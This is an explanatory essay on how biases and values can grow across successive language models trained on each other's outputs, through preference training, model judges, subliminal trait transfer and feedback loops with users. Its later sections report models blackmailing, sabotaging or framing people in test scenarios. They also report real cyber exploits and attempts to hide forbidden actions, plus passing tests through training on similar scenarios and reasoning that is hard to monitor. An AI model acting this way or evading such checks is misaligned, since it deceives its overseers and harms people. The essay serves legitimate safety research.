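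The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives each pair the following loss:

loss = −log σ(*β* × (Δ<sub>chosen</sub> − Δ<sub>rejected</sub>))

Each Δ is the change in the log-probability of an answer since the round began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger *β* keeps the model closer to its starting point. At the start of a round both changes are zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 for every pair. To lower the loss, the model must make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, even if it already strongly favours the chosen answer, because the loss depends only on changes made during the current round. DPO therefore pushes the model further towards the chosen answers at the start of every round, whereas imitation training has no effect on average once the model matches its training data.

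Continued training keeps each generation close to the previous one, which has already moved away from the original model, while restarted training keeps each generation close to the original.

The results depended largely on this difference. Under continued training, the lucky trait grew in every run with 80, 120 or 160 pairs per round, and in some runs it reached an extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and reckless advice hardly grew at all. The early generations scored about the same as the original model, so a test after the first round would have given almost no sign of the later growth.

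Under restarted training, neither the lucky trait nor misanthropy grew significantly in the standard runs. Roe and colleagues then tried to force growth with larger datasets and higher learning rates. A constant learning rate combined with a large dataset raised the lucky score, but it stopped rising after the second round. The highest learning rates mostly produced incoherent models.

The growth seems to require both a contrast between better and worse answers and weights that carry over from one round to the next. Continued training alone does not explain it, since the same researchers found no significant growth when Qwen3-4B repeatedly imitated its own documents without restarting.

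In another version of the experiment, the rejected answers came from the model two generations back instead of the original model, and the lucky trait still grew reliably. Roe and colleagues explain that DPO will push the trait further whenever the newer of the two models shows more of it, even if the difference is too small for their scoring to detect.

### Growth without an obvious breakdown

When traits grew under imitation, the text usually became incoherent. Under continued DPO, a language model still rated the answers in most lucky runs as highly coherent. Coherence dropped sharply in only three of these runs, all of which used many pairs per round and a low *β*.

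The researchers also measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each point in a text. It rose as the lucky trait grew, so the models were expressing superstition in more varied ways instead of repeating one formula. In the three runs that lost coherence, the branching factor rose at first and then fell.

The coherence score largely failed to capture one change in the text. By the fourth round of a bliss run, the average sentence had become much shorter, and the model comforted users with strings of fragments such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." A developer could detect this by tracking sentence length, but only if they thought to do so. Roe and colleagues consider continued DPO the most worrying of their settings because a model can become much more biased while still appearing to work.

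### How closely this resembles real updates

The experiment is meant as a simplified version of a developer repeatedly updating a model on user feedback. Developers collect users' preferences between answers, and many build each update on the last. But the experiment's result depends heavily on the assumption that users always prefer the newer model.

In Roe's pairs, the newer and older answers differed mainly in the implanted trait, so preferring the newer model amounted to preferring the trait. Successive versions of a commercial model differ in many ways, and users will like some changes, dislike others, and make conflicting choices. In the flattery example, flattery doesn't grow if a judge picks the flattering answer 50% of the time, and it declines if the judge picks it 40% of the time. A developer would probably also include other training data and test for known problems between updates.

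The setup with rejected answers from two generations back is somewhat more realistic, since a company is more likely to compare recent versions than to keep using its first one, but it still labels answers by age. A better test would let people, or a separate model, choose between the answers of successive versions without knowing which was newer. It would also include sycophancy, which Roe and colleagues tested only under imitation. They name it as a natural candidate for growth because users may consistently prefer agreement.

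One proposal is to limit how many rounds of DPO build on one another, restarting from the original model in between. The accompanying experiments support this for the traits tested. A restart may discard useful changes from earlier rounds unless the model can relearn them from the new preference data, and the experiments did not measure this loss.

### A judge that likes short answers

Ren and colleagues used a judge that did read the answers. They trained Llama-2-7B on a public collection of conversations from Anthropic. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, and the judge, another language model, ranked them by helpfulness. The top answer became the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one. Each round continued training the model from the previous round.

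Nobody had asked the judge to consider the length of the answers. As training went on, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the starting model's more and more often, but the answers also kept getting longer. They became much longer than those of a model that was trained by conventional reinforcement learning from human feedback and did not learn from its own answers in repeated rounds.

Ren and colleagues then told the judge, "you are a laconic agent and prefer concise answers". The answers still got longer, but more slowly, and stayed about as helpful. A stronger demand for brevity made them significantly less helpful, presumably because a very short answer often can't contain what the user needs.

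They interpret the growth in answer length as the amplification of a bias in the model's prior, as their theory predicts. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a bias in the judge. Language models used as judges are known to favour long answers, though an unbiased judge might also favour them if they are more complete. The instruction changed only the judge and slowed the growth, so the judge's preferences clearly mattered. GPT-4 may also favour long answers, in which case part of the apparent gain in helpfulness came only from length.

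The remedy works only for a bias that somebody has noticed. Length is easy to count, but a judge could also favour a political assumption or a habit of agreeing with the user without anybody knowing to add a sentence about it. Ren and colleagues leave open how to restrain a harmful bias without first identifying it.

### Predicting the size of the push

Breeders of plants and animals have long had a formula for how far selection moves a trait:

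*R* = *h*² × *S*

The selection differential, *S*, is the difference between the average of the selected parents and the average of the whole population. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting change in the next generation. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres more milk than the herd's average, and *h*² is 0.3, the next generation should give about 3 litres more than that average.

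In a chain of language models, the candidate answers are the population and the ones the judge keeps are the parents. Suppose a model answers questions about gambles, and each answer gets a score from 0 (cautious) to 1 (risky). The average score of all candidates is 0.40. The spread, meaning the standard deviation among candidates for the same question, is 0.30. The agreement, meaning the correlation between the judge's preferences and the scores, is 0.5. The expected average of the kept answers is then about

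0.40 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.55

If training brings the next model to the average of its training examples, *h*² is 1 and the next model also scores about 0.55. Selection doesn't shift the score if all the candidates are equally risky or if the judge's preferences are unrelated to risk. A judge that prefers less risky candidates has negative agreement and pushes the score down.

The full formula for the selection differential has a third factor, the selection intensity, which is how far above the mean the kept candidates are on average in the judge's ranking, measured in standard deviations. When a judge keeps the best two of six candidates from a normal distribution, the best is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, so the intensity is 0.95. Leaving it out treats it as 1, which changes the forecast only from 0.54 to 0.55. The omission would matter more if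 the judge kept only the best candidate, which would give an intensity of 1.27 and a forecast of 0.59, or kept three, which would give 0.70 and about 0.51.

A five-week project in July 2026 tested this arithmetic on Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. It first trained the models to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model imitated those. Across 340 rounds, the average score of the kept answers predicted the next model's score with a typical error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change.

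The more useful forecast used only measurements from the first round. It predicted a run's final score with a typical error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. The no-change forecast is easy to beat because the experiment was designed to produce change. Simply extending the first round's movement would have been a harder baseline to beat. A version with random noise also gave a range of likely final scores. These ranges were meant to contain 80% of the actual scores but contained 89%, so they were slightly too wide.

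Two interventions, each tried only once, suggest that spread and agreement help cause the change. In one run, the candidates had become so similar that the score had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the judge's choices began to change the score again. In another run, risk-taking had risen almost to the top of the scale. Replacing the judge with a rule that always kept the least risky answers reversed the rise.

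Mixing original data directly into the training set keeps a model near its starting point, but offering that data to a judge as extra candidates can have the opposite effect, because it gives the judge more to select from.

Most of the forecasting error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge may prefer risky answers when they are better written than the cautious ones, then lose this preference once training has changed both. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, such changes raised some scores and lowered others. The project covered two small models, short chains and two narrow traits. It measured one of the traits from what the models wrote about their coding rather than from their code.

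It also trained the models by imitation, so a model can't be expected to score above the average of the answers kept in each round. DPO has no such limit, because it rewards any further movement away from the rejected answers, so *h*² could exceed 1. Nobody appears to have tested whether the formula still predicts well in that case.

### When the model is its own judge

If a model also judges its own answers, its errors in judging matter as much as its preferences. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate a sentence, criticise the translation and revise it, up to ten times. Each model kept a revision only if it gave that revision a better score than the previous version. The models' weights did not change, so this was a retelling chain with a selection step.

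In one example, a Yoruba sentence said that some four-month-old mice used to have diabetes and no longer did. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. A human rater scored this translation −11 on a scale where 0 is perfect and −25 is worst, and GPT-4 gave it the same score. After two revisions, the translation still got the animals' history wrong and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now rated it as perfect.

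The researchers call the average difference between a model's scores and the true ones its self-bias. They had a graduate student rate 50 translations per model before and after ten revisions. Self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Google's Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, while the translations did not measurably improve. The texts did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to automatic measures.

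Xu and colleagues also tested the selection step of self-rewarding training, in which a model writes several answers and trains on the ones it rates best. The table shows the self-bias for the top-rated translation, with quality measured automatically instead of by human scores.

| Candidates per sentence | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE | 14.8 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
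| Mixtral-8x7B | 12.4 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.8 | 14.1 | 19.8 | 20.7 | 20.9 |

The model's preference for its own writing is one possible explanation, but selection by any unreliable judge will produce some growth of this kind. Suppose 32 translations are equally good, and an impartial judge makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The top-rated translation will look about 10 points better than it is, because it is the one with the largest error in its favor. The same applies to revisions, since the model keeps those it happens to overrate.

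A model trained on answers that a judge overrated learns whatever made the judge overrate them. Xu and colleagues expect training to increase the bias further, but they did not train any models on the selected translations. They found that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias and led to real improvements. That feedback came from a program with access to a correct translation, and developers usually lack a correct answer for the tasks where they most need a judge.

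### Is it really a preference for their own text?

Later work has separated favouritism from ordinary errors, since a judge that cannot solve a mathematics problem may vote for a wrong solution whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still voted for it. They then replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

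After this correction, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. On a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B had a 37.6% probability of voting for its own answer when that answer was worse, only 4.9 percentage points higher than its probability of voting for equally bad answers from other models.

The remaining preference was stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models. It was about zero or slightly negative in models with up to 3 billion parameters, 9.2 points in the 14-billion model and 11.9 in the 32-billion model. Xu and colleagues had found that the largest LLaMA2 model was more resistant to self-bias. The two results are compatible, because a larger model may make fewer errors as a judge and still be better at recognizing text like its own.

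*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined what triggers self-preference. Models made selections instead of writing text, so the judges had no style to respond to. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

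Hiding the labels does not solve the problem when there is text to judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Together, the two results suggest that judges respond to a label when there is one, and also to something in the writing.

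The second cause is harder to remove for a developer who uses one model to choose training examples for its successor. The successor will probably write somewhat like its predecessor, and a judge that favours this style could strengthen it in every round, even with all names hidden. A judge from a different family of models should help, at least if it has different preferences. None of these studies trained successive models on the judges' choices, so they provide evidence that judges persistently favour a style, but not that the style grows stronger over generations.

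### Loops that pass through users

A model may already have influenced the people who choose between its answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model learns opinions from its users, repeats them to everyone, and then learns again from users who have become more confident.

In one mathematical model, an AI and a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, imprecise measurement at every step. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the AI's estimate already includes that person's own earlier belief, so each person counts the same evidence repeatedly.

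Whether the group's belief converges on the true number depends on the product (*N* − 1) × *λ*<sub>1</sub> × *λ*<sub>2</sub>, where *N* − 1 is the number of people, *λ*<sub>1</sub> is how much the AI trusts each person, and *λ*<sub>2</sub> is how much each person trusts the AI. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other's stated certainty at a tenth of its value. With 100 people and a trust of 0.1 on both sides, the product is 1. With a trust of 0.2 it is 4, so each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by four. New measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so they soon stop mattering. Qiu and colleagues prove that the belief converges on the true number if the product is at most 1, and has zero probability of doing so if the product is higher.

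They describe the first outcome as lock-in to a false belief, but they count any belief that isn't exactly right as false, so the group may settle very close to the truth. If the measurement errors average out to zero, the final belief is as likely to be too high as too low. The proof therefore shows how a group can become far too certain, but it gives no reason to expect a drift in a particular direction. Such a drift would require a bias in the early evidence or in how the AI combines it. The model also keeps trust constant, although they note that people tend to trust each voice less in a larger group.

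They then simulated such a loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, which held opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy read all the opinions, summarised them and presented itself as an authority. On all four topics, the copies' opinions converged near one end of the range. On whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

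The same language model played both the simulated people and the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect that model's own leanings on each topic. A useful comparison would have been an authority that did not read the group's opinions, because if opinions had still moved just as far, the loop would not have been the cause.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT through another website. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. In all three cases with enough data, the trend turned downwards when the site switched to a newer version of either model. Among the most active users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically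 significant.

A new model version can change what people write for many reasons. It may, for example, be better at a particular kind of task. The data do not show that the newer versions learned from users' opinions or that users' beliefs changed. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds the selection step to such a loop. Users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, the next model trains on them, and the users' tastes shift a little towards what the new model produces. If tastes stayed fixed, the kind of output users prefer would come to dominate wherever the chain started. When tastes follow the model, any kind can dominate if it is common enough at the start, because users come to like what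 they see most. The proof requires that kind to make up more than three quarters of the initial output and users' tastes to be close to it already.

If each round also includes enough data from a fixed outside source, the loop has only one end point, and the starting advantage no longer matters. The bound that Wei and colleagues derive for the model's side of the loop guarantees a single end point only when more than five sixths of the data come from outside, even if users have almost no preferences. Much less may be enough in practice, as in the flattery example, where half was more than enough. The outside data also determine where the end point lies, so a developer who chose them badly would steer every later model towards the same mistake.

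## What the chains imply for values across successive AI models

AI companies use their current models to write training examples, grade answers and run experiments for the next ones. A company's series of models therefore looks somewhat like a training chain, and some researchers worry that its values could drift far from what anyone intended, through steps too small to cause alarm. The argument has four premises:

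1. Models shape the data, the judges or the training of their successors.
2. They have slight value tendencies that their developers did not intend.
3. These tendencies pass on to the successors.
4. Correction is too weak to cancel them.

In a research agenda on AIs that improve other AIs, Quintin Pope imagines a model that cleans training text by removing whatever it judges factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group, it will remove favourable texts about that group a little too often. The next model trains on the remaining texts, becomes more biased, and cleans them again.

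Suppose the collection starts with equal numbers of favourable and hostile texts, and each model in turn removes 20% of the remaining favourable texts and 10% of the remaining hostile ones. The favourable share falls from 50% to 47% after one round, 36% after five and 24% after ten. If each model instead filters the original texts in the same proportions, the share stays at 47%. All four premises could hold in both cases, so they are not enough to determine whether a tendency grows.

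### How models shape their successors

Models influence their successors' training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic taught its Claude models to handle ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote requests for advice from imaginary users who could get what they wanted by breaking a rule or evading oversight. It then improved the requests, answered them, and rewrote the answers to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's explanation of how Claude should act and why.

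Distillation is a more direct route, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's answers or, in some versions, the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. Developers often use it to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one.

Models also act as judges. Roe and colleagues note that earlier models may write the candidate answers used in preference training or help rank them. Kutasov's team used a language model to discard training conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly.

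AI-led research is the newest route by which one model's values could reach the next. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. No part of the work was fully autonomous. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it could share their errors.

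The 26% does not measure influence over values. Pope argues that a model's training data largely determine how it behaves, while changes to its architecture or training algorithm are mostly value-neutral. The Decoder puts Claude's share of Anthropic's production code at more than 80% in spring 2026, but much of that code is probably value-neutral too. A few thousand examples of good behaviour may affect the next model's values more than a program that speeds up its training. But research also involves choosing which data to keep and which tests to run, and a biased model could make those choices badly.

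There is good evidence that models have unintended tendencies. Kutasov and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers attribute this mainly to gaps in its safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. On this account, the tendency came from human writing rather than from an earlier model.

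### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering out training examples that openly show a bad tendency may not stop a model from learning it. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the rest. Although the student had seen no mention of owls, it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. They also passed on a tendency to give harmful answers in this way.

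Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. Suppose training gives the teacher a preference for owls. The resulting weight changes also slightly affect the numbers it writes. When a student with the same starting weights learns to reproduce those numbers, its weights change in a partly similar way, so it acquires some of the same preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this under simplifying conditions. A model with different starting weights would need different changes to produce the same numbers, and the researchers found no transfer between independently initialised models.

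An instruction can also give the teacher its trait without changing the teacher's weights. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), later researchers found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations. During training, the student learns to add a similar vector.

Several experiments support the shared-base condition, that both models must derive from the same pretrained model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a love of cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher skilled at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and a student from the same base became better at counting letters by learning from those answers. A student from another family scored 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.3% scored by a control that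 learned from an ordinary teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and did find transfer between teachers and students that didn't share a base model. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control student did. The table shows results for students that learned from lists of numbers.

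| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for the Pythia family. The last column includes only students that exceeded every control, so the typical gain among all students was smaller than the gains shown there. The effect can occur without a shared base, but a shared base makes it much stronger.

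Hidden transfer should be weaker when a company trains its next model from new initial weights. The risk is greater within a family of models that share initial weights. In some of Kutasov's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote examples for its own further training, the setup in which hidden traits pass on most easily.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. After learning from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained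 with, but in only about 13% without it, compared with 9% before training.

The title of Nief's work is too strong, however, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model while training all its weights. That model is far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

Most of the follow-up work measured harmless preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that a student that names owls may have acquired the teacher's liking for them or only the concept of an owl. Each experiment used one teacher and one student, so the results show that traits can pass from one model to another, but not that they persist or grow along a chain.

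### When small pushes add up

A simple formula shows what the argument needs:

drift(next) = *s* × drift + *c*

Drift is how far a model's values are from the intended ones, on some scale. *s* is the share of existing drift that remains in the next model after any correction, and *c* is the new drift that each generation adds. If the first model has no drift and *c* is 2 points, the drift develops as follows.

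| Share carried over (*s*) | Gen. 1 | Gen. 2 | Gen. 5 | Gen. 10 | Gen. 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | none |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 31.9 | 114.5 | none |

When *s* is below 1, the drift approaches *c* / (1 − *s*), which is also the formula for an attractor's position in Perez's retelling chains. In the row for *s* = 0.8, correction removes only a fifth of the drift in each generation, yet the total never exceeds 10. All four premises are true in that row, because the correction is too weak to cancel the tendency. The conclusion that values drift without limit requires the stronger claim that *s* is at least 1.

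A limit can still be too high. With the same push of 2 points, the limit is 20 when *s* is 0.9 and 40 when *s* is 0.95. Slightly improving a weak correction can therefore lower the limit a lot.

The figures in the table also hold only if every push goes in the same direction. If each push of 2 points is equally likely to go either way, the typical distance after ten generations is about 6 points instead of 20 when *s* is 1, and about 3 instead of 9 when *s* is 0.8. A judge that always pushes the same way therefore typically causes more drift than one that pushes equally hard in random directions.

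*s* depends on how much of a model's behaviour comes from its predecessor and how much of the inherited drift is removed by later training. If half the behaviour comes from the predecessor and half from sources without drift, and safety training then removes 40% of the remaining drift, *s* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Reusing the predecessor's weights would raise *s*. The push *c* can come from a judge's preferences, gaps in safety training, or side effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions.

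The traits Roe and colleagues implanted mostly held or faded under imitation, which suggests an *s* of 1 or less and little new push. When they repeatedly trained the same weights to prefer the newer model's answers, every round added a push. Both *s* and the push can vary, though. A judge's push shrinks as the candidate answers become more alike, and *s* may be low for blackmail, which developers test for, but close to 1 for a tendency nobody has thought to measure.

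The formula counts generations rather than years. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. The speedup could mean more generations per year or larger changes in each one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the estimate.

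### How company models differ from experimental chains

Unlike a learner in a typical chain, a new commercial model also learns from a vast amount of human text, which should lower *s*. In one of Kovač's sets of chains, almost nothing changed when one in 16 new texts was synthetic. Pope also cites work in which replaying 1% of the old data preserved almost all of a model's earlier performance, though that work tested skills, not values.

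However, training on human text moves a model towards what people write, which may not be what developers want. Human text contains few good examples of how an AI agent should act, and Kutasov and colleagues found that when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, it fell back on expectations it had learned from such text. Fresh human data can therefore reduce inherited drift while introducing a bias of its own.

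Developers also have written specifications to return to, unlike players in the telephone game, who can't look at the original message again. Every new Claude model can learn directly from the constitution. Using the constitution made a large difference in Kutasov's experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests before training on advice it had written itself, and in about 1% afterward. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answers with the relevant part of the constitution in view, the rate was 19%. Imitation alone would not make the trained model behave so much better than the model that wrote its lessons.

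A specification can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications.

In Kutasov's procedure, the older model interpreted the constitution, so any bias in its interpretation could enter the training data. Pope warns that repeatedly training models on data selected by models could change how they interpret words. A constitution with the same wording would then have a different effect.

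Another difference is that developers test their models and can choose which one's output to train on, whereas in most chain experiments every generation passes on its output, however bad. Kutasov's team had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in the fictional dilemmas. They could also discard a bad batch of examples or train the model again.

Changing the architecture probably matters less. It may weaken hidden transfer between models, but a model with a new architecture can still learn a bias that is openly expressed in the training text.

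The biggest obstacle to applying the chain experiments to AI values is that they tracked politeness, political leaning, irregular verbs, superstition and choices between gambles, which are mostly matters of style or opinion. A model's aims show up in what it does over a long task, especially when it could get further by breaking a rule. A model may write more gloomily than its predecessor and still do the same things when it controls a computer. The experiments therefore suggest a mechanism by which values might drift, but they provide little evidence about how fast aims would change.

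### What tests between models can miss

Testing each model against the previous one is a poor way to detect slow drift. Suppose *s* is 1, every generation adds 2 points, and a developer investigates any increase of more than 5 points over the previous model. The developer would never investigate, even after 20 generations and 40 points of drift. Comparing each model with the first would trigger an investigation at the third generation, but the developer would have to keep the original model or its scores, and keep using a test that newer models have not learned to recognise.

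A good score may also reflect training on scenarios like those in the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very unlike those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

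Selection can make this worse over several generations. A company that always builds on the model with the best test score favours good values, but also any habit that merely looks good in the test. In Ren's experiments, for example, the outside checker left the planted bias in place because it could not detect it. If a judge also slightly favours such a habit in every round, and each model starts from the last one's weights, the effect could build up as it did in Roe's preference training.

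Testing the teacher does not fully reveal what its students will learn either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to love bears using documents about that preference. First-person documents produced a stronger preference in the teachers than third-person documents did, but those teachers' students acquired less of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often picked up traits related to the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loves emerald might make its student favour similar colours, so a test for emerald alone would miss part of the change.

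One remedy would be to look for differences between the old and new models without deciding in advance what they are. Pope proposes collecting many conversations from both models, grouping them by subject, and having another model label the groups. If 90% of the positive statements about geese came from the new model, researchers would learn of a change they had not thought to test for. This method would still depend on the labelling model, and it would miss changes that don't show up in conversation.

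That visibility may be declining. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly worries about problems that don't show up in a model's answers or written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activations directly.

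Anthropic also screens what its AI agents do as they work. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to KSL. Such screening can stop a forbidden action, but it is much less likely to detect a slight bias shared by thousands of training examples that are each acceptable on their own.

### What recent models add to the argument

Recent models still misbehave despite their safety training. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents do not show whether the tendencies came from an earlier model.

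The evidence on how well correction works is mixed. In Kutasov's experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the training material did not resemble the test. Improvements from such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning. But in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

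The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training barely helped outside the test, and their successes came from a few carefully designed datasets on older Claude models. Lindsey summarised a broader problem in a plan for future research, without a comparable experiment. Together, the accounts suggest that correction can be strong when developers know what they want to teach and have found a good way to teach it, but they are not evidence that the same is true for every tendency.

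Neither work is a chain experiment. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tested different ways of training the same models. They did not follow a value through several generations in which each model helped train the next, so their results cannot provide an estimate of *s* for any real series of models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies slow the development of new models by setting limits on pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training) and other measures. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds that uncertainty about alignment is a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors) without human oversight. The limits could allow time for correction,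 but Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model, among other things, to be honest and harmless.
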